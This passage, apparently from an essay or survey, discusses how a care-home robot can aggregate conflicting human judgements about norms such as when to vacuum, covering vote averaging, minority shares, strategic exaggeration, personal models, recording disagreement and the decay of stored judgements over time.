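One way to handle disagreement is to average people's weights, as *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) did to combine 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine users. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that a minority then wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population. The result assumes two groups, each with identical members, and options that vary equally in all directions. By the paper's formula, a minority of 30% wins 26% of disputed cases if the groups disagree about half of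 all comparisons, and only 13% if they disagree about five in six.

People can also exaggerate to move the average, and Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a report that moves it wherever the majority wants. When neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. Following a randomly chosen person each time would give the minority its proportional share and give nobody a reason to lie, but staff would not know in advance whether the corridor would be noisy. Medians are harder to manipulate than averages, and Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion between the people who disagree.

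Using a separate model for each person preserves each person's view. *StARS* (2026) takes this approach to robot actions, including vacuuming, using methods from recommender systems. The approach suits decisions that affect one person, such as whether an assistant may share that user's data or a robot may vacuum one resident's room. In a shared corridor, a robot can't satisfy both a cook who wants it to vacuum and a night nurse who wants silence. Personal models also don't show what people demand of one another, which is what makes a standard a norm. Someone who enjoys the sound of a vacuum cleaner may still object to anyone using one during the rest hour.

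The robot can record disagreement when it collects answers, instead of reducing them to one verdict. The norm formula of Malle and colleagues represents a norm's strength and prevalence separately, so the robot can record that 70% approve and 30% strongly object. The manager can then decide how many people must object, or how strongly, to stop the vacuuming, and can change that threshold later without collecting new answers.

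### When norms change

Even a correct judgement can go out of date. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, report a general shift towards permissiveness. A care home's norms may also change suddenly when a new manager arrives or a light sleeper moves in.

Suppose each of the home's verdicts has a 20% chance of being reversed every year. An answer that was correct a year ago has an 80% chance of still being correct and conveys 0.28 bits, the same as a new answer from someone who is wrong one time in five. After two years the chance is 68%, including cases where the verdict changed and then changed back, and the answer conveys only about 0.1 bits. Thousands of stored judgements may therefore be less useful than they appear, particularly since a change such as a new manager can reverse many of them at once.

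If the robot discards old answers quickly, it adapts to changes but has fewer answers to average out mistakes. If it keeps them for years, it may go on following a norm that staff have abandoned. To decide how long to keep answers, it can repeat a small random sample of old questions each month. If nearly all the new answers match the old ones, it can keep its records for longer. If several have changed in the same direction, it should ask staff the related questions again, starting with those where acting on an outdated answer would do the most harm.
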